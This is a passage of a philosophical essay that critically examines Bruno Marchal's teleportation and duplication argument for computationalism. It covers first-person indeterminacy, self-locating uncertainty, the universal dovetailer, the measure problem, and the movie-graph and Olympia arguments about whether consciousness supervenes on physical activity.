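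Marchal does not try to refute the objection, and he could not do so with his definitions, because a traveller who survived and a newly created replica would write the same things in the diary. He calls saying yes to the doctor an act of faith, and he came to believe that nobody could scientifically communicate the answer to his childhood question about the amoeba. Someone who thinks the copy is a different person can accept all the figures for the 1,024 diaries and still say that the traveller should expect to die in Brussels.

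A related objection accepts the operation but not the duplication. The copies in Washington and Moscow are two people, since one may catch a cold while the other stays healthy. If the traveller were identical to both, the copies would be identical to each other. So in lines 2 and 3 of the argument, "I survive" cannot mean that someone in the relevant city is identical to me. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what we care about in survival does not require identity and can hold between one person and two successors. Marchal needs something like this view, but he relies on the everyday sense of "survive", which developed in a world where nobody had a double.

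### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick's theory of personal identity, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), offers a different way to accept the operation and reject the duplication. On this theory, a later person is me only if they continue me closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. If only the Washington machine works, the person who steps out there is me. If both machines work, the two copies tie, and neither is me. In step 5, the person in Brussels has my original body and continues me more closely, so I should be certain that I will stay in Brussels.

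Marchal replies that step 5 contradicts any version of this theory that measures closeness in space and time. This is correct, but a defender of Nozick could say that it counts against step 5. The dispute is about line 2 of the argument. If Nozick is right, whether I survive in Washington depends on whether a machine in Moscow is working. A technician who unplugged that machine at the last moment would save my life without changing anything in Washington. That is hard to believe and gives Marchal a good reason to prefer line 2. But line 2 doesn't follow from the first assumption, which concerns a single patient and a single replacement, so one could consistently say yes to the doctor and still deny that one would survive duplication.

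### The no-cloning theorem

According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose a device can copy particles in state A and particles in state B. If it receives a particle in a superposition of A and B, its output is a superposition of "both particles are in A" and "both particles are in B", because quantum processes preserve superpositions. A successful copy would be a different state, with two separate particles each in the original superposition, so the device has failed to copy the particle. If being me depended on the exact quantum state of my brain, nobody could send me to both Washington and Moscow.

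Marchal replies that the experiment copies the state of a digital machine. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum system, and the no-cloning theorem does not prevent copying a Turing machine's tape. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, which he doubts, a digital simulation of it could still be copied like any other data.

This answers the objection in principle, but making the first copy would still be difficult. Measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it, so if the substitution level were that fine, no scanner in Brussels could reliably obtain the description that step 1 needs. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state, but it destroys the original. A person whose survival required such a transfer could therefore make the journeys in steps 1 and 2 but not those in steps 3 to 5. Marchal says his argument requires teleportation to be possible only in principle,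 and he allows the scanner to find the right description by luck. Someone already running as a computer program would not need luck, because a technician could copy the program.

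## Is the person about to be copied uncertain of anything?

Before she enters the machine in Brussels, the traveller can write down everything that both copies will record in their diaries. Marchal says that she still cannot predict what she will experience. He assumes mechanism as a thesis about experience, and with it that she will survive the copying. Someone who grants both assumptions may still doubt that anything is left for her to predict.

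### Which "I"?

John Clark, a regular contributor to the Everything list, argued with Marchal about this for years. Clark's objection was that "Where will I be?" is a clear question if "I" will refer to one person afterwards, but here it will refer to two. Everyone in Brussels can correctly predict that the Washington copy will see Washington and the Moscow copy will see Moscow, and Clark asked what else there was to predict. He added that if "the traveller" means anyone who remembers being the traveller, then the traveller will see two cities.

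The physicists Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, find a similar ambiguity in the word "my". They imagine a woman called Freya whom a machine will copy this afternoon. When she says "my thoughts this morning", she means one set of thoughts, but "my thoughts this evening" could mean either of two. Our language has no settled rule for such cases because nobody has needed one, though people who reproduced by splitting in two, like amoebas, would presumably have one.

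Marchal replied by appealing to the diaries. In this version of the experiment, each copy gets a cup of coffee on arrival. The traveller writes a prediction before the machine starts, so it appears in both diaries, and Marchal counts it as correct only if both copies can confirm it.

| Prediction | Washington copy | Moscow copy |
|---|---|---|
| I will die | wrong | wrong |
| I will find myself in Washington | right | wrong |
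| I will find myself in Moscow | wrong | right |
| I will find myself in both cities at once | wrong | wrong |
| I will find myself in one of the two cities, but not both | right | right |

Only the last prediction passes. The first fails because Marchal assumes survival, and someone who thinks the machine kills the traveller would mark it differently. Clark accepted that the traveller can expect coffee, since everyone gets coffee whatever "I" refers to. Marchal thought this settled the matter. By the same reasoning, she can be certain that she will find herself in exactly one city, since both copies do, but she cannot be certain which city it will be.

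This is a good answer to the charge that the question is meaningless, because Marchal specifies which predictions count as correct without having to decide which copy is the traveller. But the test does not show that she is ignorant of anything. Suppose a publisher sends a manuscript to two printers, knowing that one will bind it in red and the other in blue. No single answer to "what colour will the book be?" is correct for both editions, but the publisher knows everything about the covers. "Washington" fails Marchal's test for the same reason "red" fails here, which is that it is correct for only one of the two copies.

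The comparison with a book fails because each copy learns which city she is in when she opens her door, while a book never learns what colour it is. There must therefore have been a time when she didn't know which city she was in.

### Before and after the copying

Suppose the copies wake in identical boxes without windows. Each knows that there is one copy in each city, but not which one she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing who, where or when one is, even when one knows all the impersonal facts. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, illustrates it with an example from David Lewis. Two gods live on different mountains and know every fact that one can state without words like "I" and "here", but neither knows which god he is.

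Such uncertainty can affect what someone should do. In a story by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil is safe in his base on the moon when he learns that his enemies on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him, who believes he is Dr Evil on the moon. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. If so, he has a strong reason to surrender. By the same principle of indifference, each copy in a closed box should assign a probability of ½ to being in Washington and ½ to being in Moscow.

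The traveller in Brussels, by contrast, knows who she is, where she is and what time it is. Someone who goes to bed at eleven may know she will wake in the dark with no idea of the time, but this doesn't make her uncertain about the time at eleven.

One could reply that the traveller should already have the expectations she knows she will have in the box, because she will learn nothing about the machines in the meantime. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a principle of this kind, and it is reasonable for someone with one future. But the copy in the box wonders "is this Washington?", and the traveller can't wonder the same thing beforehand, because if she asked that question in Brussels, the answer would be no.

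### The same dispute in many-worlds physics

If Everett is right, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Philosophers have long argued about what an experimenter could then be uncertain of. Ismael (2003), in *How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, quotes Simon Saunders's statement of the problem. Probability seems to require that one possibility comes true and excludes the others, and Everett denies that this happens.

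The physicist Lev Vaidman argued that the uncertainty comes after the measurement. In his thought experiment, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and the result determines which of two rooms she wakes up in. Like the copy in the closed box, she doesn't know which room she is in until she opens her eyes, so until then she doesn't know the result in her branch.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2004 that the experimenter is not uncertain beforehand and does not need to be. To decide rationally, the experimenter only has to care about her successors in the right proportions. Suppose Moscow is freezing, Washington is mild, and the traveller can pack either a heavy coat or a light jacket, which the machine will copy along with her. If nine copies will arrive in Moscow and one in Washington, she should probably pack the coat. She might do so because she expects to be cold, or because nine people she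 cares about will be cold. We can't tell which from her packing, so her behaviour is no evidence that she is uncertain.

Saunders and David Wallace used Lewis's account of persons to defend the claim that there is uncertainty before the measurement. On this account, a person is a whole history extended through time, and two histories can share their early part, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Two people were therefore in Brussels all along, and each could wonder which of the two she was. However, they shared one brain and one act of wondering, so nothing about that act made it one woman's rather than the other's.

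Ismael rejects a simpler way to restore uncertainty, by saying that only one of the later observers will be me. They all stand in the same physical relations to the person before the measurement, so any fact that made one of them me would have to be non-physical. She instead attaches the probabilities to the result "here", where each later observer uses the word for her own branch. Each observer can then use the probability to judge how surprised she should be by what she sees, given the history they all share.

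Nobody can refer beforehand to one of these later results without specifying what it will be. Ismael treats this as a limitation of language. If worlds came in flavours, she says, an experimenter could ask what the result will be in the chocolate world.

The same approach works for the copies. If the traveller asks where "the copy in Washington" will be, her description already contains the answer. If the technicians call the copies Chocolate and Grape and don't say where each is going, she is uncertain about that, but they could tell her. Once they have told her everything, she knows every fact about the copies that she can ask about. Marchal is right that no prediction naming one city will satisfy both copies. But unless one accepts that there are already two people in Brussels or that the self is non-physical, ignorance of a fact begins only after the copying, when each copy may not know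 which city her box is in.

### Why one half?

Marchal based the probability of ½ on the symmetry between the two cities, but physics does not require this number. Jones and Müller point out that Freya could assign any probability from 0 to 1 to seeing a green room after the copying, and no measurement by an outside observer would contradict her.

The symmetry disappears in Marchal's case of one simulated Washington and nine identical Moscows, where counting copies gives Moscow a probability of 9/10 and merging identical experiences gives it ½. Marchal found that merging causes problems if applied everywhere. In the next stage of his argument, computers somewhere run every possible continuation of a brain's present state. If the brain has n on/off inputs, it has 2ⁿ possible input patterns at the next moment. Merging leaves one copy of each pattern, all with the same weight.

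With 20 inputs, there are more than a million patterns, and hardly any of them would look like the continued sight of a room. The traveller should then expect her experience to turn into white noise, like television static. Since our experience isn't like that, Marchal concluded that either computationalism is false or we must give up merging. He tried giving weights to whole histories of computation instead of single moments, but admitted that he had never been able to define the weights.

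Counting copies is not obviously better. Aircraft often carry several computers that do the same calculation, so that the others can take over if one fails. If the simulation in Moscow ran on a system like this, one could count each room several times, and the traveller's odds of finding herself in Moscow would rise just because the system had backups. Whether those are extra copies or one well-protected copy depends on what counts as a separate computation, and the diaries can't settle this because their contents are identical.

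Jones and Müller prove that counting copies also conflicts with two other plausible principles. Suppose a machine copies Freya and her friend Wigner together into 1,000 laboratories, and someone tosses a fair coin in each. If the coin lands heads, the machine makes more copies of that laboratory's Freya, until there are 99 of her. If it lands tails, there is only one. The machine never copies Wigner again. Everyone then wakes up and says how likely it is that the coin in their laboratory landed tails.

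About 500 coins land tails, so there are about 500 Freyas in tails laboratories and 49,500 in heads laboratories. By Elga's principle, each Freya should give tails a probability of about 1%. Half the Wigners are in tails laboratories, so each Wigner should give tails a probability of 50%.

Now suppose each Freya had learned her laboratory's number before the toss. All the Freyas face the same procedure, so the number seems irrelevant and should not change their expectations. But once a Freya knows that she is in laboratory 17, the other 999 laboratories no longer matter, and she and Wigner are considering one toss of one fair coin. They have the same information about the experiment and use the same theory, but she is still almost sure that the coin landed heads, while he thinks the chances are even.

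The theorem is that three assumptions cannot all be true. The first is Elga's principle, and the second is that irrelevant information should not change one's predictions. The third is that if I know that somebody who shares my theory and knowledge is almost sure of something, I can be almost sure of it too. One could reject the third by saying that Freya and Wigner have different evidence, because only Freya has to consider how many people are in her situation. But then anyone who denies that she was uncertain in a special way before the toss has to explain why waking up took her from 50% to 1%, when she knew she would wake up whatever happened.

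### A robot with a diary

Suppose a robot makes the journey instead. It keeps a diary but experiences nothing. No prediction that names one city will be correct in both copies' diaries, and ten trips will produce the same spread of diaries as before.

Ordinary computers already do something like this. On Linux, a running program can call a function named fork, which duplicates the program along with its memory. Both versions then continue from the same line, but the call returns 0 in the duplicate and some other number in the original. If the program stored a prediction of this number before the call, the prediction will be wrong in at least one version, even though an engineer could explain exactly what will happen in both. People don't generally take this as evidence that the program is conscious.

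Ismael gives an example that doesn't need a diary. A perfectly round particle decays into two indistinguishable particles, which fly off in opposite directions. The laws determine when this happens and which two directions the particles take. But both particles have the same history, so neither particle's history determines which way it went. She observes that this happens in any system with the right symmetries.

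1-indeterminacy occurs wherever one thing with a record becomes two things with different records, so it cannot show by itself that mechanism leaves out consciousness. The traveller's case may be special because there is something it is like for her to open the door, but computationalism assumed from the start that she has such experiences, and the copying provides no new evidence that she does.

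This objection applies to anyone who takes the traveller's inability to predict as proof that she is more than a machine. It does not affect Marchal, who defined the first person by the contents of diaries and never argued that mechanism leaves anything out.

### First-personal facts

A better argument that third-person descriptions are incomplete would have to be about experience directly. List offers one against physicalism, which he understands as the view that the physical facts fix all the others. In an illustration he borrows from Lewis, the positions of the dots on a printed page fix the shape of the picture, so the picture could not be a circle instead of a triangle unless some dots were different. List argues that the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience in this way.

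1. Some facts about experience are first-personal. They hold from a particular subject's point of view.
2. Physical facts are third-personal. They hold from no particular point of view.
3. Third-personal facts do not fix first-personal ones.
4. So physical facts do not fix all the facts about experience.

List thinks premise 3 is the least controversial, and Lewis's example of the two gods supports it. The gods know all the third-personal facts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Thomas Nagel made the same point about himself. A complete description of the world would include everything Thomas Nagel thinks and feels, but not the fact that he, the reader of the description, is Thomas Nagel.

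But premise 3 applies to robots too. If two robots were on the two mountains, each with a complete map of the world that didn't mark its own position, each would lack information about which mountain it was on, although neither experiences anything. So the difference between conscious and unconscious things must come from premise 1.

Many philosophers of language would reject premise 1. When List says "I am in Munich", they think he states the same fact as someone who says "Christian List is in Munich", and that only the words are first-personal. List replies that this view fails to do justice to the world as he finds it. It seems to him that part of what needs explaining is that he is this person, having these experiences. He cites Chalmers, who also thinks we may have to accept "I am David Chalmers" as a basic fact. But Chalmers calls that fact "thin" compared with the facts about consciousness,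 and says accepting it would require a much smaller revision of materialism.

List believes that first-personal facts are richer than this. "It is now 2024" is true only at certain times, but it doesn't belong to anybody's point of view, whereas "I am seeing bright sunlight" does. This distinction seems right, but it assumes that there is something it is like to see sunlight, so it wouldn't help someone who doubts that machines can have experiences decide either way.

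The argument is an odd one to use against mechanism because, as List notes, it would also refute standard dualism. If we add an immaterial soul for each person to the inventory of the world, we only add more third-person facts, and the inventory still leaves out which soul is mine. Penrose's new physics would face the same problem. If List is right, every third-person account of the mind is incomplete in this way, whether or not the mind is a machine.

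### Can we do without "I"?

Some philosophers doubt that thoughts containing "I" are special. Their opponents often cite a story by John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about it. He stopped only when he realised he was the shopper. It seems no belief about "the shopper with the torn bag" could have made him look in his own trolley until he also believed "that's me".

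The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes the best-known attack on this conclusion, made by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever in 2013. They accept that an "I"-thought moved Perry but deny that every action requires one. When François ducks to avoid a bullet, they explain this by his beliefs that François is about to be shot and that ducking will save François, and his desire that François not be shot. José Luis Bermúdez objected that François could have all these attitudes and still not duck if he did not believe that he was François.

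His friend Anaïs might share the same beliefs and desire but run for help. Cappelen and Dever would say that François's ducking is an action available to him but not to her. Stephan Torre replied that having an action available is not enough. If Anaïs had a magical power to make François duck but didn't know it, she would presumably not use it.

The copies in their boxes are a less magical example. Each has a coat and a jacket, and each believes that the Moscow copy should put on her coat before going outside. The Moscow copy can do this, but she has no reason to choose the coat over the jacket until she learns that she is the Moscow copy. Using her name instead of "I" doesn't help, since both copies have the same name. This seems to favour Torre, at least for people who are uncertain where they are.

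Even so, a thought that plays the role of "I" need not involve experience. Ruth Millikan proposed that each of us has an inner name for the person whose body we know how to move directly. A warehouse robot needs something similar. When it is told that unit 7 must stop, it has to connect "unit 7" with its own brakes. If "I"-thoughts are needed for action, engineers will have to build them into robots, and if they aren't, they are no evidence of a special fact about the traveller.

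### Predictions that nobody else can check

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, takes the traveller's question more seriously than Clark did. He imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan her brain and run it in a simulation. She asks her doctor whether she will really wake up there. The doctor, a physicalist, laughs and says that this is not a question, because she already knows that there is a human being now and that a computer will be running a simulation later.

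No experiment could settle the question for an outside observer, because a mere replica with the patient's memories would also say that she had just woken up from her deathbed. Müller objects that the doctor's answer gives the patient no guidance when she badly needs it.

Marchal would answer her differently, because he assumes that people survive a correct digital replacement, which already implies that she will wake up. The traveller's question arises only if we grant this and there is more than one place to wake up.

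Jones and Müller describe the common difficulty with a property they call Restriction A. A physical theory has this property if, for some experiments, even a complete description does not give joint probabilities for what everyone involved will observe. They introduced it while studying Wigner's friend, a quantum thought experiment from 1961. The friend makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result, while the physicist Eugene Wigner, who is outside, describes the friend and the laboratory as in a superposition of different results.

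Jones and Müller argue that copying produces a similar gap without any quantum physics. In their example, a machine copies Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Technicians then erase both copies' memories of the rooms and merge the two into one woman. She feels continuous with the Freya who arrived that morning, but it's unclear whether "I was in the green room" is true of her. Before the experiment, Freya would like to assign probabilities to the colour she will see. Classical physics has a variable for the colour in front of each copy, but none for the colour in front of Freya.

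This result is precise, but it does not answer Clark's objection. A theory can lack a variable because the theory is incomplete, or because there is nothing for the variable to stand for. Clark would say that once we have a colour for each copy, we have all the colours there are. To show that something is missing, we need an independent reason to think that Freya should have a single expectation.

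Müller finds such a reason in cosmology. Some theories imply that random fluctuations will eventually produce vast numbers of short-lived brains with false memories, called Boltzmann brains. If most observers with my present memories are Boltzmann brains, it may seem that I should expect my surroundings to dissolve at any moment. A physicist who wants to avoid this conclusion needs a rule connecting what exists with what an observer should expect to see next. This is a stronger reason than the patient's wish for guidance, but self-locating uncertainty about the present could also answer it, since a person can ask now whether she is a Boltzmann brain.

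His own theory starts from the observer's expectations instead of a description of the world, and uses the mathematics of information and computation to assign probabilities to those expectations. According to Müller, it implies that one should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. It therefore rules out the simple counting of copies that gave Moscow a probability of nine in ten. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the theory as an active research programme rather than a settled solution.

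Müller's theory would be hard to test in the cases that matter here. A traveller who went through the machine a hundred times could compare her diary with the theory's predictions, but every possible diary would belong to some copy, including diaries that contradicted the theory completely. The theory is also meant to predict only observations that can be defined objectively, such as hearing a detector click. Müller does not claim that it can predict whether an agent will feel joy or be conscious at all.

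## From copying people to deriving physics from computation

Nobody has built the machine in Brussels, but Marchal argues in the last three of his eight steps that everyone is always in the traveller's position when making predictions. He concludes that the laws of physics must follow from facts about computation. "Mechanism" here still means the thesis about experience, in the form called computationalism.

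### Step 6: a simulated Moscow

In step 6, the technicians rebuild the traveller inside a computer simulation of Moscow instead of in the real city. The argument assumes that a digital brain can have her experiences, and a brain learns about its surroundings only through the signals that reach it. A computer that supplies the right signals can therefore give her the experience of arriving in Moscow. The more detailed the simulation, the longer it will take her to notice anything odd. Until then, she will write "Moscow" in her diary, just as she would in the real city.

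This argument uses video games to update the old one that we cannot tell waking from dreaming, which Marchal finds in Plato's *Theaetetus* and Descartes's *Meditations*. He concludes that the traveller's expectations should be the same whether the machine at the other end builds a body or runs a simulation. The earlier steps gave the same result for delays, so his general rule is that what she should expect does not depend on when or where the technicians rebuild her, or on whether her new surroundings are real.

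Some philosophers hold that a person's thoughts depend partly on the world around them, so that someone who had only ever received signals from a computer could not think about Moscow. In his 2000 version, Marchal allowed for this by defining a person's "generalised brain" as whatever part of the universe their consciousness requires. If that includes the street outside, the technicians have to copy the street too, which is harder, but the rule still applies.

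### Step 7: a program that runs every program

Step 7 introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that generates and runs all programs. In round k, it runs one further step of each of programs 1 to k. If it ran the programs one after another, the first one that never halted would keep the rest from starting. It could not avoid this by skipping the programs that never halt, because no program can identify all of them in advance.

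| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Steps run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | | 3 |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | | 6 |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | 10 |

Step j of program i runs in round i + j − 1, so every step of every program eventually runs. The millionth step of program 1,000 runs in round 1,000,999, after about 500 billion steps in total. The dovetailer handles programs that read data by treating each program with each possible input as a separate case.

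Infinitely many programs do any given calculation, because adding idle instructions to a program does not change what it computes. The dovetailer runs them all, so if a digital machine can be in the state my brain is in now, the dovetailer reaches that state infinitely often.

Marchal asks what I should expect to happen when I drop a pen, if a computer somewhere is running the dovetailer forever.

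1. By mechanism, my present state is a state that a digital machine can be in.
2. The dovetailer reaches that state infinitely often and continues from it in every way that a program can.
3. Each continuation is a reconstitution of me, like the one in the simulated Moscow.
4. By the rule from step 6, it makes no difference that these reconstitutions are simulated, far away or billions of years late.
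5. So what I should expect to see when I let go of the pen depends on all the continuations together.
6. Physics is the science that predicts such observations. The laws of physics must therefore follow from a measure on the continuations.

A measure assigns weights to collections of things, as probability assigns weights to collections of outcomes. The argument does not require a high substitution level. Even if the technicians had to copy the whole Milky Way to preserve my experiences, some program would simulate the Milky Way, and the dovetailer would run it.

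Standish also concludes that I cannot tell which program I am, because infinitely many programs have matched my experiences so far and will diverge later. Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion by considering what a machine can prove.

This also gives Marchal an answer to John Clark, who denied that the traveller in Brussels has anything to be uncertain about. Each of the dovetailer's programs has only one future, given its input, so a person whose state occurs in many of them can wonder now which one she is in, as the copies in their closed boxes can wonder which city they are in. This ordinary self-locating uncertainty is the only kind step 7 needs. But step 7 also needs a way to weigh infinitely many possibilities, which the rule from step 6 does not provide.

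### The measure problem and white rabbits

When I let go of the pen, it falls in some continuations, and in others it hovers or turns into a bunch of flowers. Members of the Everything list call the lawless continuations "white rabbits", after the rabbit with a pocket watch in *Alice in Wonderland*. For every program that simulates an orderly world, there are many that simulate the same world up to this second and something absurd afterwards. If all these programs had equal weight, I should expect absurdity. Since pens fall, anyone who accepts step 7 has to explain why lawful continuations have more weight.

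Weighing single moments led Marchal to predict white noise, so he turned to whole histories of computation. He argued that finite histories can be ignored because there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers. Histories that never end can read an endless stream of input digits, so there are at least as many of them as there are real numbers, which is a larger infinity. He concluded that finite histories have no weight and that computationalism makes us immortal. But this follows only if no single history has any weight of its own, since a measure that gave some finite histories positive weight would not imply immortality.

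The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one such measure, which favours short programs by halving a program's weight for each extra binary digit. A program that follows simple laws can be short, but one that also produces a rabbit at a quarter past three has to specify the time and the rabbit. If that takes 50 more digits, its weight is smaller by a factor of about a million billion.

Standish uses similar weights. He groups programs that do the same thing for their first k steps, and gives each group the total weight of all the programs that eventually run or simulate one of its members. He says the result does not depend on which universal computer one starts with. The standard result for such weights is weaker, since changing the computer can change them by a fixed factor, which may be large.

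This is the most promising answer to the white rabbits, but Marchal thought it worked only if my generalised brain was the entire universe. It gives weights to programs, while I need weights for the places where my present state occurs inside them. The dovetailer is itself a short program, and it runs the white rabbits as well as the orderly worlds. Giving it a large weight does not settle how to divide that weight among the histories it contains. Forgetting makes the division harder, because two people with different pasts can reach the same state once they have forgotten the difference. Marchal hoped that such merging would help explain quantum physics, but it also convinced him that nobody would find the measure by intuition.

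He regards the missing measure as a research problem. If the correct measure predicts white rabbits, mechanism is false, which he sees as an advantage because it makes mechanism testable. This is a fair reply to the objection that he has not derived physics, since step 7 claims only that physics must be derivable. However, it assumes that a correct measure exists. If many measures were equally good, mechanism and a running dovetailer would give me no reason to expect the pen to fall. Since I do have such a reason, that would count against either mechanism or the claim that the dovetailer is running.

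### Step 8: what if the universe is too small?

Step 7 assumes that a computer runs the dovetailer forever. A universe in which this could happen is called "robust". Standish says the dovetailer would only have to run long enough to produce every experience a human being could have. Even this is an enormous requirement. If the dovetailer takes programs in order of length, more than 10³⁰¹ programs come before the first one with 1,001 binary digits. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some of the shorter programs might eventually simulate conscious beings, but probably only after a vast number of steps.

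One can therefore accept the first seven steps and say that our universe is not robust. The dovetailer's copies of me would then never exist, so they could not compete with my ordinary brain. Marchal admits that this is logically possible but calls it "ad hoc and disgraceful". That seems harsh, since most people who give this reply would have doubted that such a computer existed before they heard his argument. Standish connects a small universe with ultrafinitism, the view that there is a largest number, because in a small universe there would be a largest number ever computed. But the universe could run out of room to write numbers down even if there were no largest number.

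Marchal uses step 8 to argue that the size of the universe does not matter, because experience does not depend on physical activity. He rejects the view that consciousness supervenes on physical activity, under which two machines that go through exactly the same physical changes must have the same experiences.

What a machine computes, by contrast, depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. Standish gives the example of two programs, one that applies "and" to two registers and one that applies "or". If both registers contain 1, both programs produce 1 and the machines go through the same states, but if one register had contained 0, the results would have differed. Marchal and Tim Maudlin both use conditionals like this last one, called counterfactuals, to separate computation from physical activity.

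### The movie-graph argument

Marchal published his version in French in 1988. It became known in English as the movie-graph argument, and Standish describes it roughly as follows.

1. An artificial brain consists of a network of simple parts in a glass plate, which signal to one another with flashes of light. It has a dream, and a camera films all of its activity.
2. Technicians cut some of the connections and start the same dream again. They project the film onto the plate, so that each part that has lost a signal receives the same flash from the projector at the same moment.
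3. Every part of the network does what it did before. If experience supervenes on physical activity, the brain has the same dream.
4. The technicians cut the remaining connections. The parts of the plate now have no effect on one another, so the technicians can take the plate away, and the dream should continue in the film.
5. The light that shines through the film now has no function either, so they can switch it off. This leaves a strip of film moving through a projector.
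6. Motion is relative, so a still film and a moving observer would do just as well. Whether there is a dream would then depend on whether somebody is moving past the film.

The last line is absurd, so Marchal rejects the claim that experience supervenes on physical activity. Line 3 is plausible if only a few connections are missing. If a cosmic ray happened to trigger a broken part of my brain at exactly the right moment, I would hardly notice. Line 4 is much weaker. The plate's parts keep lighting up in the original pattern until the technicians take it away. Removing it ends that activity, so someone who thinks experience supervenes on activity can say that the dream stops. They could even say that it stopped earlier, when the last connections were lost, because parts that act on one another differ physically from parts that merely light up in the same order.

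Standish raises a different doubt, that playing the film back need not produce a second dream. The film exists only because the brain once had the dream it records, and a different dream would have produced a different film. He notes that Marchal tries to exclude this reply by asking whether experience supervenes on what is happening at a particular time and place.

In *The MGA revisited*, LizR (2015) asked the Everything list how the claim that different materials can support the same experience could show that matter is not fundamental. In the discussion that followed, Bruce Kellett denied that line 6 follows. He thought only the states themselves matter, not how fast anyone observes them or whether they change at all. This view avoids making consciousness depend on an observer, but it implies that a film lying in a drawer could support an experience.

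Brent Meeker, another member of the list, objected that consciousness has to be consciousness of something. He argued that the film is not conscious in this world because it does not interact with its surroundings. LizR suggested simulating the surroundings as well. Meeker replied that the result would no longer be surprising, because it would only be a simulated world with conscious people in it, and their world would not seem inert to them.

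### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin's 1989 argument deals more directly with counterfactuals. He named his two machines, Klara and Olympia, after a woman and a mechanical doll in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. In Standish's summary, Klara performs a conscious computation, and Olympia goes through the same sequence of states by reading them from a recording. If any of the states had been different, Klara would have responded, but Olympia would have kept following the recording.

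Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara to each step of the recording, with each copy already advanced to that point in the computation. If a state ever differs from the recording, the copy attached to that step takes over. The combined machine would now respond to any change as Klara would. But no state ever differs, so all the copies stay idle.

Suppose a switch connects the copies to Olympia. With the switch on, the machine has all the right counterfactuals, and a computationalist should apparently call it conscious. With the switch off, it only plays a recording. Its activity is the same in both cases, so if the recording alone is not conscious, consciousness does not supervene on activity. According to Marchal, Maudlin then tried to change computationalism to keep materialism, while Marchal kept computationalism and changed materialism.

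One could instead say that Olympia is conscious even with the switch off. Standish points out that Maudlin tacitly assumes a machine that simple can't be conscious. Computationalism as Marchal defines it does not imply this assumption, because it leaves open whether a recording might also be enough for survival. Most computationalists would deny that a recording is enough, but they need a further premise to do so.

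Standish reports an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein, who in 2015 described Olympia as an oracle machine, which can look up answers instead of working them out. Olympia's oracle is the stored output of an ordinary computation. Klein argued that this is not the sort of computation on which consciousness might supervene, so a computationalist need not say that the switch makes her conscious. The distinction is reasonable for a machine that looks up everything, but it will be harder to apply to intermediate cases, since ordinary programs also store results to save time and nobody has said how much a conscious program could look up.

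Standish develops another objection, based on the many worlds of quantum physics. If Everett is right, anything that could have happened to the machine does happen in some branch, so the copies of Klara are not idle everywhere. Even a machine without inputs sometimes suffers an error, and in some branches the copies would have to take over. But Standish does not think this saves the case for matter. He argues that Everett's multiverse contains every possible human experience and is therefore robust, so step 7 applies to it. This argument is too quick, because step 7 depends on how much weight each experience has, and a multiverse that obeys a single physical law might weight experiences very differently than a dovetailer that runs every program. The physical law would then still help to explain what people see.

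Standish also suggests that a program with no inputs cannot be conscious. He argues that dreams are not a counterexample, because a sleeping brain processes its own random noise. If he is right, neither Marchal's dreaming plate nor Maudlin's machine was conscious to begin with.

Peter Jones, who posted his views to the Everything list as 1Z (2006) in *Re: Numbers, Machine and Father Ted*, has a simpler reply. A physical system has dispositions as well as activity. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility is a physical fact. Similarly, a machine with copies of Klara connected to it differs physically from one without them, because it would respond differently to a change. A materialist can therefore say that consciousness supervenes on a machine's activity and dispositions together.

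Anyone who says that only the right computation produces experience has already accepted something like the claim that parts which never do anything could make the difference between experience and none, strange as that may seem. This is because what a machine computes depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. Maudlin's example is therefore a problem for computationalists who think that experience supervenes on activity alone, but it does not show that a computation could produce experience without a physical machine.

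Marchal thinks that his own argument avoids the issue of counterfactuals. Replying to Rudnyi (2017), *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, he said that the movie-graph argument assumes that a computation is a logical relation which needs no physical assumption. Mathematicians can define computation without mentioning matter, but that doesn't show that a computation can take place without matter. If Marchal means that an actual computation needs nothing physical, he is assuming what step 8 was supposed to prove.

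### Can arithmetic run a program?

If experience does not need physical activity, something else must replace the running dovetailer, and Marchal proposes arithmetic. Code numbers turn "after j steps, program i is in state s" into a statement about whole numbers, which a finite calculation can verify if it is true. Arithmetical truths therefore describe everything the dovetailer would do. Marchal holds that these truths are enough, because a person inside a computation could not tell a physical computer from arithmetic, just as they could not tell a physical city from a simulated one.

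The comparison with step 6 is misleading, because both cities in step 6 depended on a working machine. 1Z (2006) made this objection earlier in the same exchange: "You need a UD -- a UD which exists." White may be able to force checkmate in four moves from a certain position even if nobody has played those moves. Similarly, it may be true that a certain program would pass through the state of a person in pain if it were run, although nobody is in pain because nothing has run it.

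Marchal's third assumption was only that statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of us. Bruno Marchal (2018) defended it by remarking that parents do not take their children out of school when a teacher tells them that there is no largest prime. This is a good defence of arithmetical truth, but step 8 needs a stronger assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes platonism as the view that abstract mathematical objects exist and do not depend on us or our language. One can accept every theorem about primes without accepting this view. 1Z (2009) pointed the list to work by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who argued that mathematicians may not mean it literally when they say that a number exists. In an exchange with Kellett, Bruno Marchal (2019) faced the blunter objection that arithmetical realism is false because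 numbers are not things. He answered that his realism about arithmetic is much weaker than realism about mathematics in general.

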